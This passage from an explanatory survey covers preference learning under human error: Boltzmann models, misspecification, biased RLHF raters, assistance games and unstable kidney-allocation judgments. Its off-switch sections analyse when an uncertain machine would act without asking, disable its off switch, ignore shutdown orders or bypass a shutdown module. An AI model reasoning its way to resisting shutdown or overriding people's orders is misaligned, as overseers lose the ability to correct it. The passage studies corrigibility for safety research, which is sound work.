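| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Boltzmann | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Naive procrastinator with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

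Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one. But neural networks plan only approximately, which lowered scores by about as much as the added flexibility raised them. When the researchers replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm, the score for the optimal person rose to 98.1%, roughly ten points above either learned planner. However, the exact algorithm scored only 8.7% with the Boltzmann person, whose noise it did not allow for. The researchers concluded that learners would need both data and known facts about human bias, at least until networks became better at planning.

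The assumption that people plan almost optimally was essential. Without the optimal starting point, the average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. Yet for the optimal person, the version without this starting point predicted moves in new grids better than the version with it, at 72% against 64%. This illustrates Christiano's point that accurate prediction is the wrong standard for a model of what people want.

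### When mistakes are informative

A learner can infer more from a person who makes errors of a known kind than from a perfectly rational one. If the person at lunch were perfectly rational and liked doughnuts better, they would take one every day, whether the difference was 0.85 or 0.01. If they were a Boltzmann chooser, how often they took the salad would show the size of the difference. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan prove that in some problems a learner can infer everything about the reward function from Boltzmann behaviour but nothing from rational behaviour.

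They also tested this in simulation, where they knew the true rewards. A rational planner values each action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of what is likely to follow, and takes the action with the highest total. The researchers changed one part of this calculation at a time, for example by adding noise to the choice, exaggerating the odds of good outcomes, or shortening how far ahead the person looked. In 20 small random decision problems, they tried various strengths of each error and gave the learner the correct model. Every error except a distorted view of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the learner inferred more than it could from a rational person.

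A driving simulation shows why. A driver who plans far ahead merges into traffic the same way no matter how much they like speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, while one who cares less about speed merges and stays in lane. The learning algorithm began with four equally likely reward functions. It gained about one bit of information from the short-sighted driver, enough to halve the possibilities, and almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead.

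The advantage disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When it treated systematically biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than its prior. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of error but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. But it needed a precise model to learn more than it could from a rational person. Nobody has such a model for real people, so the result is stronger evidence that modelling errors is worthwhile than that human irrationality helps the learner in practice.

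### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human error will exactly match how people behave. This mismatch is called misspecification, and it matters a great deal whether a small amount of it causes a small or large mistake in the preferences the learner infers. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove that either can happen.

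Their negative result covers tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any set of observations and any assumed model of the person, they construct a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred reward function has a squared error more than half the largest possible. They do this by adding a bias towards the actions in the learner's data. They think real people are unlikely to be like this.

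Their positive result is a bound:

expected squared error ≤ (2 / c) × D

D measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c reflects how sharply behaviour responds to changes in the reward function. Halving D halves the bound, so better models of people give better guarantees about their preferences. The bound requires that exactly one reward function fits the data best, and that behaviour responds regularly to rewards. Roughly, the second condition means that making chocolate more rewarding never causes someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. The researchers give a simple navigation task that breaks this condition.

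They then collected play from ten people in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed nearly perfect play was wrong about where they were trying to land. The error shrank as the researchers moved the assumed model towards the players' real behaviour, and the researchers saw no sign of a small mismatch causing a disastrous mistake.

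Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues compare reward functions by the numerical distance between them. Two reward functions can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders, as happens with tiny rewards of opposite sign, so Skalse and Abate compare the rankings instead. They prove that an arbitrarily small error about either how much a person discounts the future or how actions affect the world can leave the learner with a reward function that bears little resemblance to the true one.

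For example, suppose a learner assumes that a person values a reward at the next step at 98% of its value now. The learner can add to its reward function a bonus of 980 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving one step later. Under its assumption the two cancel, so the addition doesn't change how the person would act, and no observation can rule it out. If the true figure is 99%, the penalty is worth 990 on entry, so entering the room brings a net loss of 10. A machine that planned with the true figure and this reward function would have a reason to avoid the room, though the person may have nothing against it. Multiplying the bonus and the penalty by a thousand multiplies the loss by a thousand, so even a very small error about discounting can cause a large loss.

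A wrong value of β changes the size of the inferred preferences but not their order, provided that the right value is the same for every choice. If the lunchtime learner assumed β = 2, it would still put the doughnut ahead, but by 0.42 instead of 0.85. This assumes that the learner knows the person's whole policy. With only a few observations, a wrong β still makes the learner too confident or too cautious.

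These findings are compatible because the learner in the experiments by Hong and colleagues had to infer only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which left no room for hidden bonuses and charges. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the reward functions a learner considers, but the limit must not exclude the true one. A designer can probably manage this for landing a spacecraft, but it is much harder for preferences over whole future lives, which Russell wants machines to learn.

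### Biased and inattentive raters

RLHF also relies on a model of human error. Developers usually assume that raters are Boltzmann-rational with the same β for every judgment, which treats them as equally reliable on every question. In fact, raters are more reliable on some questions than on others. In one experiment, psychologists described Linda as an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most people thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

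Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each judgment its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the answer the rater chose reflects a cognitive bias. The formula for β is then:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(s × (D − h)))

Here h is a threshold and s sets how steeply β falls as D passes it. β is near 1 for a judgment that is probably sound and near 0 for one that is probably biased. The judge looks at the chosen answer as well as the question, so a rater who answers the Linda problem correctly keeps full influence.

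Suppose three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the sound one. With β = 1 for all four, the best-fitting reward model scores the biased answer 1.1 higher. With β = 0.1 for the three and 0.9 for the one, it scores the sound answer about 1.7 higher, because the one rater's choice now has more weight than the other three combined.

The researchers tested the method on questions about 29 cognitive biases, with three biased judgments for every sound one. Training with the method raised a language model's accuracy from 42.4% to 67.6%. Training on the same judgments with the usual fixed β reduced accuracy to about 1.8%. Other fixed values did not help, as expected if changing β for all judgments at once mainly rescales the rewards. With five biased judgments for every sound one, the method still reached 53.5%.

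These are large effects, but the researchers simulated the biased raters by labelling the biased answer as preferred. The method also works only where the judge detects the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with training on a fixed β. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct a judge that systematically got it backwards. Since β never falls below zero, the method can ignore a biased judgment but cannot learn from it, unlike the learner in Chan and colleagues' experiments.

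The questions also had correct answers, so there was little doubt about what counted as a mistake. The researchers recognise the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say, but reply that they do this only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for the Linda problem but weaker for a rater who prefers a comforting answer to an accurate one, because that might be a bias or a preference. A check for known biases also doesn't cover raters whose judgments vary from day to day for no apparent reason.

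Inattention needs a different remedy, because a person's judgment can be reliable about one aspect of a task and worthless about another. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may carefully keep it away from a laptop but forget how close it comes to people. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a separate β for each feature of the task. Their robot infers from the demonstrations which features the teacher neglected, discards what it had inferred about those features, and keeps the rest. It then shows the teacher two movements that differ in a neglected feature, asks which is better, and explains what to look at.

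In simulation, the revised starting beliefs beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with real users, these beliefs and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and combining them helped more. The robot needs a list of features that includes everything that matters, and it assumes that a teacher given an explanation considers only the features mentioned in it.

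### People who do not yet know what they like

Someone new to films may try many genres before discovering she likes thrillers best. Her early choices are poor evidence of her preferences because she is still learning what she likes, not because she is biased. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, study what an observer can infer from her choices without seeing how much she enjoyed each film, and find that this depends on how she learns.

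The observer could assume only that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. It can then do well with a simple rule, predicting that she likes best whatever she chose last. If her total regret is at most some amount, the observer's is at most that amount plus 1. But the researchers prove that no method can guarantee learning how much she likes everything else. Once she has settled on thrillers, her choices do not show whether comedies are a close second or she can't stand them. The rule also only copies her, so an assistant can't use it to do better than she does.

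A stronger assumption is that she chooses Boltzmann-rationally, based on estimates of her own enjoyment that become accurate over time. She will then keep watching the occasional comedy, and how often she does so shows how much she likes comedies. The researchers prove that an observer can then learn the whole reward function from how often she picks each genre, provided that the observer knows β and the sum of all the rewards, and that her estimates improve fast enough.

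*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistance game that a person and an assistant play over many rounds. The person's preference can differ from round to round, but the person observes the current preference before each move, so the game does not cover people who are still finding out what they want.

### An assistant with a model of the builder

An assistance game also needs a model of human error, because the machine has to interpret what the person does while both are acting. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the Minecraft assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant did not know which house the builder wanted, so most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and earned a penalty, and it learned to place hardly any. The simulated builder needed about as many actions with this assistant as without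 it.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which blocks will earn a reward and what the builder will do next. A search procedure adapted from DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero then uses these predictions to compare possible moves. This assistant built about 27% of the house itself.

The simulated builder matters as much as the algorithm, since an assistant trained with an unrealistic partner may misread real people. Earlier assistance games mostly used builders that planned their moves or learned them by reinforcement, and these can behave very differently from humans. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their builders by imitation and found that the best models combined imitation with search. A model that imitates people also reproduces their typical mistakes, so the researchers didn't have to list the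 builder's biases.

Real players rated the resulting assistant as considerably more helpful than one trained mainly to imitate, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the player broke a single block, it removed the other excess blocks.

This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can cope with real human behaviour, but it depends on the kind of help that Shah and colleagues gave one version of their learner. A model that predicts a builder's moves from the goal has to be trained on builders whose goal the researchers already know. In Minecraft, the researchers know the goal because they can show people which house to build. Nobody can collect similar data on people who smoke every day and wish they didn't, because that would require knowing what those people really want.

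## The off-switch game with a human who makes mistakes

A wrong model of human error can make a machine unsafe as well as inaccurate. An assistant that relied on the present-bias learner, for example, would hide the doughnuts. If its owner then ordered it to bring them back, the learner, which counts daily doughnuts as lapses, might count the order as another lapse and so give the assistant a reason to ignore it. Ignoring the order helps the owner if she really would rather eat salad, but if she wouldn't, the machine has misread her preferences and she has lost her means of correcting it.

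Russell's case for assistance games, in which a machine serves human preferences it does not know, depends heavily on the claim that an uncertain machine will let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved the claim for a perfectly rational person and then examined how much human error is possible before the claim no longer holds.

### Why an uncertain machine defers to a rational person

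The machine is considering a single action, which is worth U to the person. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability for each value U might take. It wants to do what is best for her, and it has three options:

- It can act without asking, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and accepting her decision. This yields U if she allows the action and 0 if she presses the off switch.

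The proof that deferring is best takes four steps:

1. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger.
2. Whatever U is, the larger of U and 0 is at least as good as U and at least as good as 0.
3. The machine does not know U, so it averages over the possible values. Deferring is never worse at any of them, so its average cannot be lower than that of acting or switching off.
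4. If the machine thinks that U might be positive and might be negative, deferring has a strictly higher average than either alternative.

For example, suppose the machine thinks an action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring to the person yields 6 on average, because she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, which prevents the average loss of 4.

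The machine has an incentive to defer at any level of confidence short of certainty, but that incentive can become very small. At 99% confidence, acting yields 9.8 and deferring 9.9. The result also requires the person's decision to depend on U. A machine has no reason to preserve a switch that lightning might trip, because lightning carries no information about what anyone wants.

### How much error the machine will tolerate

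Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car. Giving the child a prominent off switch would be reckless, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether something has gone wrong.

In the numerical example, suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring yields 6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 6 − 10e. This is more than the 2 from acting without asking only if e is below 0.4. If e is above 0.4, the machine does best by acting without asking, and disabling the off switch is one way to do so.

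The figure 0.4 is also the machine's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the machine defers only to someone who errs less often than its own best guess does. If it is 99% confident, it defers to someone with an error rate of up to 1%. A machine that is certain of U, rightly or wrongly, does not defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes.

A fixed error rate is crude, since people are less likely to get an important decision wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also analyse a Boltzmann-rational person, who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × U)). In the example, the machine stops deferring when β falls below about 0.04, where she would get a decision worth 10 wrong 40% of the time. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is:

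incentive = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. Uncertainty therefore helps only to the extent that her decisions follow her interests. If she presses the switch at random, S is zero, and being overruled is purely a loss.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions about normal distributions and Boltzmann choice. They show that five numbers settle what the machine does: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Deferring is worth:

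P(good) × P(allowed if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(allowed if bad) × average loss

If the person allows an action, the result is the same as if the machine had acted without asking, so deferring differs from acting only when she refuses. Deferring is better for the machine if her refusals prevent more loss on average than the gain they give up. The human error that can make deferring worse than acting is therefore an unnecessary shutdown. Someone who approves everything unread gives the machine no reason to disable the switch, since deferring to her is worth 2, the same as acting. Someone who stops every bad action but also more than two-thirds of the good ones does give it a reason.

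### What obedience costs

A person who sometimes gives mistaken orders is worse off with a machine that always obeys than with one that has learned her preferences. Suppose someone orders the drink she prefers on 80% of mornings and another drink by mistake on the other 20%. An obedient machine serves the drink she prefers only 80% of the time. A machine that has learned her preference serves it every morning, which means disobeying her on the 20% of mornings when she orders the wrong drink.

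Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove a general version of this. Their machine receives an order from a person at each step, uses all the orders so far to infer what she wants, and chooses its own action. If its model of her is correct, it does at least as well on average as a machine that always obeys, and strictly better unless she is perfectly rational. The more errors she makes, the larger its eventual advantage, but the advantage takes longer to gain because her orders are noisier evidence. As the machine learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows an order only when the order is right.

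This is a problem for the off-switch argument, because the machine loses its reason to defer as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about U. If the machine had another source, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that whether a machine defers depends on both where it can get its information and how accurate its confidence is.

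This matters only because the machine may not learn the truth. The person with the two drinks might like a change one morning in five. A machine that considers only which drink she prefers overall will count those orders as mistakes and serve her the wrong drink on those mornings. It may count her complaints as mistakes too. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the machine cannot tell from her behaviour alone whether the orders are mistakes.

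Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions to test what happens when the machine's list of relevant features is wrong. A machine whose list left out relevant features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the machine more obedient than necessary, but it still eventually reached the full advantage over an always-obedient machine. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore err on the side of including too many features.

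A wrong β does not affect the machine's actions if the machine learns by picking the reward function that makes the person's orders most probable, without using a prior. In that case, β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. The Bayesian machine, which is the best possible one when its model is correct, weighs the orders against its prior. Because β determines how much the orders count, a wrong β can change what this machine does. Milli and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the simpler method.

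The simpler method also provides a way to detect missing features. Given only one order, the machine can nearly always find a reward function that makes that order the best choice. When it cannot, the person probably cares about something missing from the machine's list of features. Milli and colleagues had the machine obey ten orders and look for such a reward function for each one separately. Unless it found one for nearly all ten, it went on obeying indefinitely. In simulation, this machine did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when they were not. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience".

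### Misleading signals

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even a small risk of human error removes the guarantee that a machine will defer. The main example adapts one from *Human Compatible*, in which a machine called Rob decides whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount between −10 and 90 to her, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice is perfectly reliable, deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a point more.

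If Alice's answer is misleading with probability e, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41e, and Rob should book without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. This threshold is far below the 10% chance Rob sees of her disliking the hotel, because a correct refusal avoids an average loss of only 5, while a mistaken one forgoes a gain of 45. Even if Alice is not foolish, her answer could mislead Rob because it mishears her, or because she is lying, deceiving herself or bargaining. A similar example exists for any error rate above zero, as long as the machine is confident enough.

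The table applies the same calculation to several sets of beliefs. Where it gives a range, every value in the range is equally likely.

| What the machine thinks the action is worth | Act without asking | Defer to a perfect judge | Error rate above which it acts without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (60%) or −10 (40%) | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Between −10 and 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
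| Between −110 and 190 | 40 | 60.2 | 25% |

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a theorem that free information cannot make a decision worse on average. But a machine that defers must also do what the person decides, and so gives up options. At an error rate of 2%, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice's answer, because it can still book the hotel whatever she says.

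The theorem about information assumes a machine that maximises expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gave extra weight to the worst case might avoid free information because the information could mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real machines will approximate it, and a machine that expects to update badly can have good reason not to listen. These objections are weaker than the one about misleading signals, because designers can choose not to build machines that give the worst case extra weight but can't ensure that users never mislead. Neth sees a drawback in that choice, since many people would want a machine to share their caution.

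Even a perfectly rational person can refuse a good action if she lacks information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, finds that in such cases the best policy for the machine is sometimes to avoid shutdown. Letting the two exchange more information never lowers the reward they can expect, but a limited channel can make the machine defer less often than it would with no channel.

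### How far the defenders' answers go

One answer is to keep the machine's uncertainty broad. The last two rows of the table show why. The booking's expected value is 40 for both machines, but the one with the range three times as wide tolerates an error rate of 25% instead of 1.2%. The finding that extra features make a machine more obedient also supports this approach. Russell's *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* lists as a current research topic safety margins for machines that may be unaware of some things people value.

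Broad uncertainty could also help in Neth's most worrying case, in which a confident machine carries out a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky permanently orange. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell expects a machine in an assistance game to avoid changing things whose value to people it does not know. This would protect the sky if the machine considered that people might value the sky's colour.

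However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty makes it easier to correct but less useful, and the loss of usefulness is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that a machine will defer to an error-prone person only if it is uncertain, but that whether an uncertain machine defers depends on the details. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons. A learner that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues do not settle how to choose a prior that favours deferring.

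These results are about machines that explicitly calculate expected values. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a calculation. So neither the guarantee nor its failures carry over directly to today's chatbots.

Another answer is to treat an override as evidence. At an error rate of 2%, a refusal from Alice lowers Rob's probability that she would like the hotel from 90% to about 16%. Rob would still ignore her, because it expects booking to be worth 2.8. The gain if she likes the hotel is much larger than the loss if she doesn't. If Rob could ask again, and her second answer were as reliable as the first and independent of it, a second refusal would be enough to stop it from booking. Booking unless she refuses twice is worth about 40.5, slightly more than booking without asking.

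Asking again answers Neth's objection when it is easy to do and the person's errors are random, as on a bad phone line. It does not help when the errors are systematic, because someone who deceives herself will probably give the same answer twice, and a machine that attributes her orders to temptation will expect her to repeat them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that even correct behaviour can leave a person's goal in doubt when the action she takes is best under more than one goal.

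Defenders can also reply that a machine should disobey when the person is probably wrong, as the car should with the toddler. Neth agrees that this is reasonable if the machine has a sensible prior. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to write down people's preferences correctly, since the machine would defer whenever the designers got something wrong. Once people can err, deference depends on the prior, and a correct prior is presumably as hard to write as a correct description of people's preferences. The defenders answer this objection least well. A broad prior reduces the danger, but whether it is broad enough depends on what the designer has left out.

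Neth also doubts that making failures rare is enough, because a single failure could be irreversible and misleading signals are common. A proof needs strong assumptions about the machine and the person, and strengthening those assumptions reduces the number of real systems the proof covers.

### A switch that does not depend on the machine's beliefs

Neither broad uncertainty nor attention to overrides helps if the machine misinterprets what it learns. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which. One machine in ten has a programming error, a plus sign in place of a minus, that makes it score the −50 as +54. A machine with this error can learn everything the person knows and still take the risky action, then ignore her order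 to shut down. The error and the −50 outcome coincide 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The most she can gain is 2, so she would be better off without the machine.

The theorems about deference assume that the machine's beliefs about the reward are correct, so they do not cover this case. Carey argues that people need an off switch precisely when such assumptions have failed. The check that Milli and colleagues propose can also fail when the machine's beliefs are wrong. Suppose a machine cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the check, and go on doing harm. If the good action is shutting down, the machine will never shut down.

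Carey's alternative is to program the machine to obey a shutdown order whatever it believes. In the example, the person can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty machine still expects more reward from continuing, so it will bypass the point where the switch works if it can. Designers could try to remove this incentive by making the reward for shutting down equal to what the machine expects from continuing. In Carey's examples, this works when the detour slightly reduces the machine's reward but fails when the detour slightly increases it.

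Carey therefore proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The machine should have no incentive to damage or bypass the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the machine's prior and reward function are wrong. Carey thinks researchers could describe such a system within the assistance game but does not give a design.

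*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for also changing the form of the machine's preferences. Preferences are incomplete if they leave some pairs of options unranked, and non-Archimedean if no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Non-Archimedean preferences could in principle rank obedience to a shutdown order above any benefit the machine expects from continuing. Christiano has suggested training machines to defer by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. This does not require the machine to think that the person is usually right, but *The Veto Variable* notes that it fails if the habit of deferring does not carry over to situations unlike those in training.

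## Kidney-allocation judgments that changed from one session to the next

The learners described so far infer a single reward function that stays fixed during observation. If someone answers the same question in two different ways, they have to treat at least one answer as a mistake. But the person may have changed her mind, in which case both answers were right when she gave them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people the same moral questions repeatedly over several days to find out how often their answers changed and whether the changes were errors.

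### The same question up to ten times

The questions were about kidney transplants, where patients outnumber organs and researchers have proposed software that reflects people's moral views. Participants saw two hypothetical patients and chose which should get the only kidney. Eight features described each patient: number of dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, hours per week the patient could work after the transplant, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance of rejecting the organ.

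Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, so someone who finished all five sessions answered each one ten times. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions to stop participants recognising the repeats. In the two easiest comparisons, seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. In one of these, patient A had waited longer, could work more, had no convictions and had a healthier weight. Patient B had more children, more years to gain, no drinking habit and a slightly lower chance of rejection.

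Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five.

They used two measures of change. Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match the answer she gave most often. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8. Model stability is about how she weighs the features. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each session's 60 answers, ran the models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients, and counted how often the predictions agreed. They then corrected for chance:

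model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 90% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

### How much changed

On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often on hard trade-offs. These figures are larger than they look, because even someone who answered ten times by coin toss would depart from her usual answer only about 38% of the time, since the usual answer is whichever one came up more. In similar studies with fewer than 50 participants, Boerstler and colleagues had earlier found that about 10% to 18% of answers to controversial questions changed. The larger study confirms the rough size of the effect and also tests how much it matters to a learner.

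People changed their answers more when they considered more features, when they deliberated longer, and when the two patients were close in overall merit by the respondent's own standards. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise, but this does not quite follow, because a Boltzmann-rational person whose values never change would also change answers most when the patients are close in merit. At β = 1, a reward difference of about 2.75 between the patients would produce the 6% figure, and a difference of about 1.39 would produce the 20%.

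Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, which is better evidence for real change. If steady noise were the only cause of disagreement, the models from the first and second sessions would disagree as much as those from the first and fifth. But the correlation was weak, at −0.12. Some disagreement between sessions is also inevitable, because a model fitted to 60 noisy answers will get a person's weights slightly wrong even if those weights never change.

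### Fewer features or different ones

The researchers divided the participants into four groups by splitting them at the median on each measure. By construction, about half of the participants count as unstable on each measure.

| Answers to repeated questions | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features at first and on fewer later |
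| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then also narrowed down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features and weighed them much the same way throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and changed how much each one counted |

In the first two groups, the feature that mattered most to each person gained influence from session to session. The third group most resembles people who have a settled view but apply it unreliably, although their views may also still have been forming.

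The fourth group is the hardest to interpret. These people may have judged each case on its own merits without trying to be consistent, or they may have answered partly at random. They decided faster than the third group, which suggests less deliberation. Keswani and colleagues also report that the shift in this group's weights rose strongly over the sessions. However, their measure adds up squared changes, so it can never fall and would also rise for someone answering at random.

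People whose judgments were less stable were harder to predict. The researchers trained two kinds of neural network on each person's own answers, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everybody's answers, pooled. One individual network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the fourth group than in the first, and the other network showed a similar pattern. For GPT-2, the gap was 5 points. GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group, so the pooled model was a poor substitute for modeling each person separately.

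Much of the gap between the groups is unavoidable. If someone departs at random from her usual answer a fifth of the time, a learner that always predicts her usual answer will still be wrong a fifth of the time. It is more informative that a network trained on one session and tested on later ones made more errors in the fourth group as the number of questions since training increased. This increase was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the other.

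### Average, follow the latest answer, or ask again

With enough repeats of a question, the order of a person's answers can help to separate noise from a change of mind. Suppose a woman answers one of the repeated questions ten times, choosing patient A six times and patient B four times. If the Bs are scattered among the As, she probably leans towards A and sometimes slips, so the learner should average her answers. If all the As came first, she has probably changed her mind, so the learner should follow her latest answers. With a fixed leaning and independent slips, all 210 possible orders of six As and four Bs would be equally likely, and only one of them puts all the As first.

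A learner that mistakes random error for a change of mind, or the reverse, can misjudge what a person prefers. If a participant prefers A and says so 80% of the time, a learner that follows her latest answer will be wrong 20% of the time, while one that takes the majority of nine answers will be wrong only about 2% of the time. But if she changes her mind after six answers for A, the majority of all her answers will not favour B until she has chosen it seven times.

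Some training methods are built to tolerate noisy answers, and others give recent answers more weight to keep up with changing preferences. *PEARL* (2026) describes a more selective version of the second approach, in which the learner re-estimates only the preferences it has begun to predict wrongly. The researchers tested it on users whose preferences they had flipped themselves, so they knew the change was real. Outside such a test, a run of careless answers would also make predictions fail.

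If the woman has not yet formed a view, neither remedy helps, because her earlier and later answers don't reflect a settled preference. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the learner keep presenting cases until her preferences settle. If she has a view but finds each case difficult, they suggest serving her current preferences while showing her where her answers conflict.

Even when a change is real, the learner may need to ignore it. People in the first two groups came to rely on fewer features. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making choices, which would favor the later answers. Both explanations predict the same choices. Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if it comes from reflection or experience, and arbitrary if it comes from fatigue or wandering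 attention. This is a sensible normative assumption, but a learner that sees only choices cannot apply it, which they consider a fundamental limitation of learning from choices. Even for legitimate changes, somebody has to decide whether the earlier or the later self should count, a question studied in formal work on changing preferences.

### Asking for reasons

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study by several of the same researchers, four participants changed their opinion about whether a feature was relevant while they were reasoning about it. Two did so when the interviewer asked why dependants mattered. Another began to treat working hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. These changes look legitimate, but a record of choices would have shown only an inconsistency. They also show that asking for reasons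 can change the preference that the researcher is trying to measure.

People's stated reasons do not always match their choices. Participants who finished all five sessions of the larger study rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the weights inferred from their choices among the people with the most stable answers, who said that more features mattered than they seemed to use. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead. Still, a system learning people's preferences could not simply use their explanations in place of their choices.

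Recording the conditions under which people answer would help to identify fatigue. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that datasets for training chatbots often include the time of each judgment, and lists other conditions that could shift a rater's answers, such as breaks, workload and what the rater had seen before. Researchers could also separately compare the two answers that people in the kidney study gave within a single session, since their values are unlikely to change much in 22 minutes. The study's measure of response stability combines these answers with ones given days apart.

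### People who have no single answer

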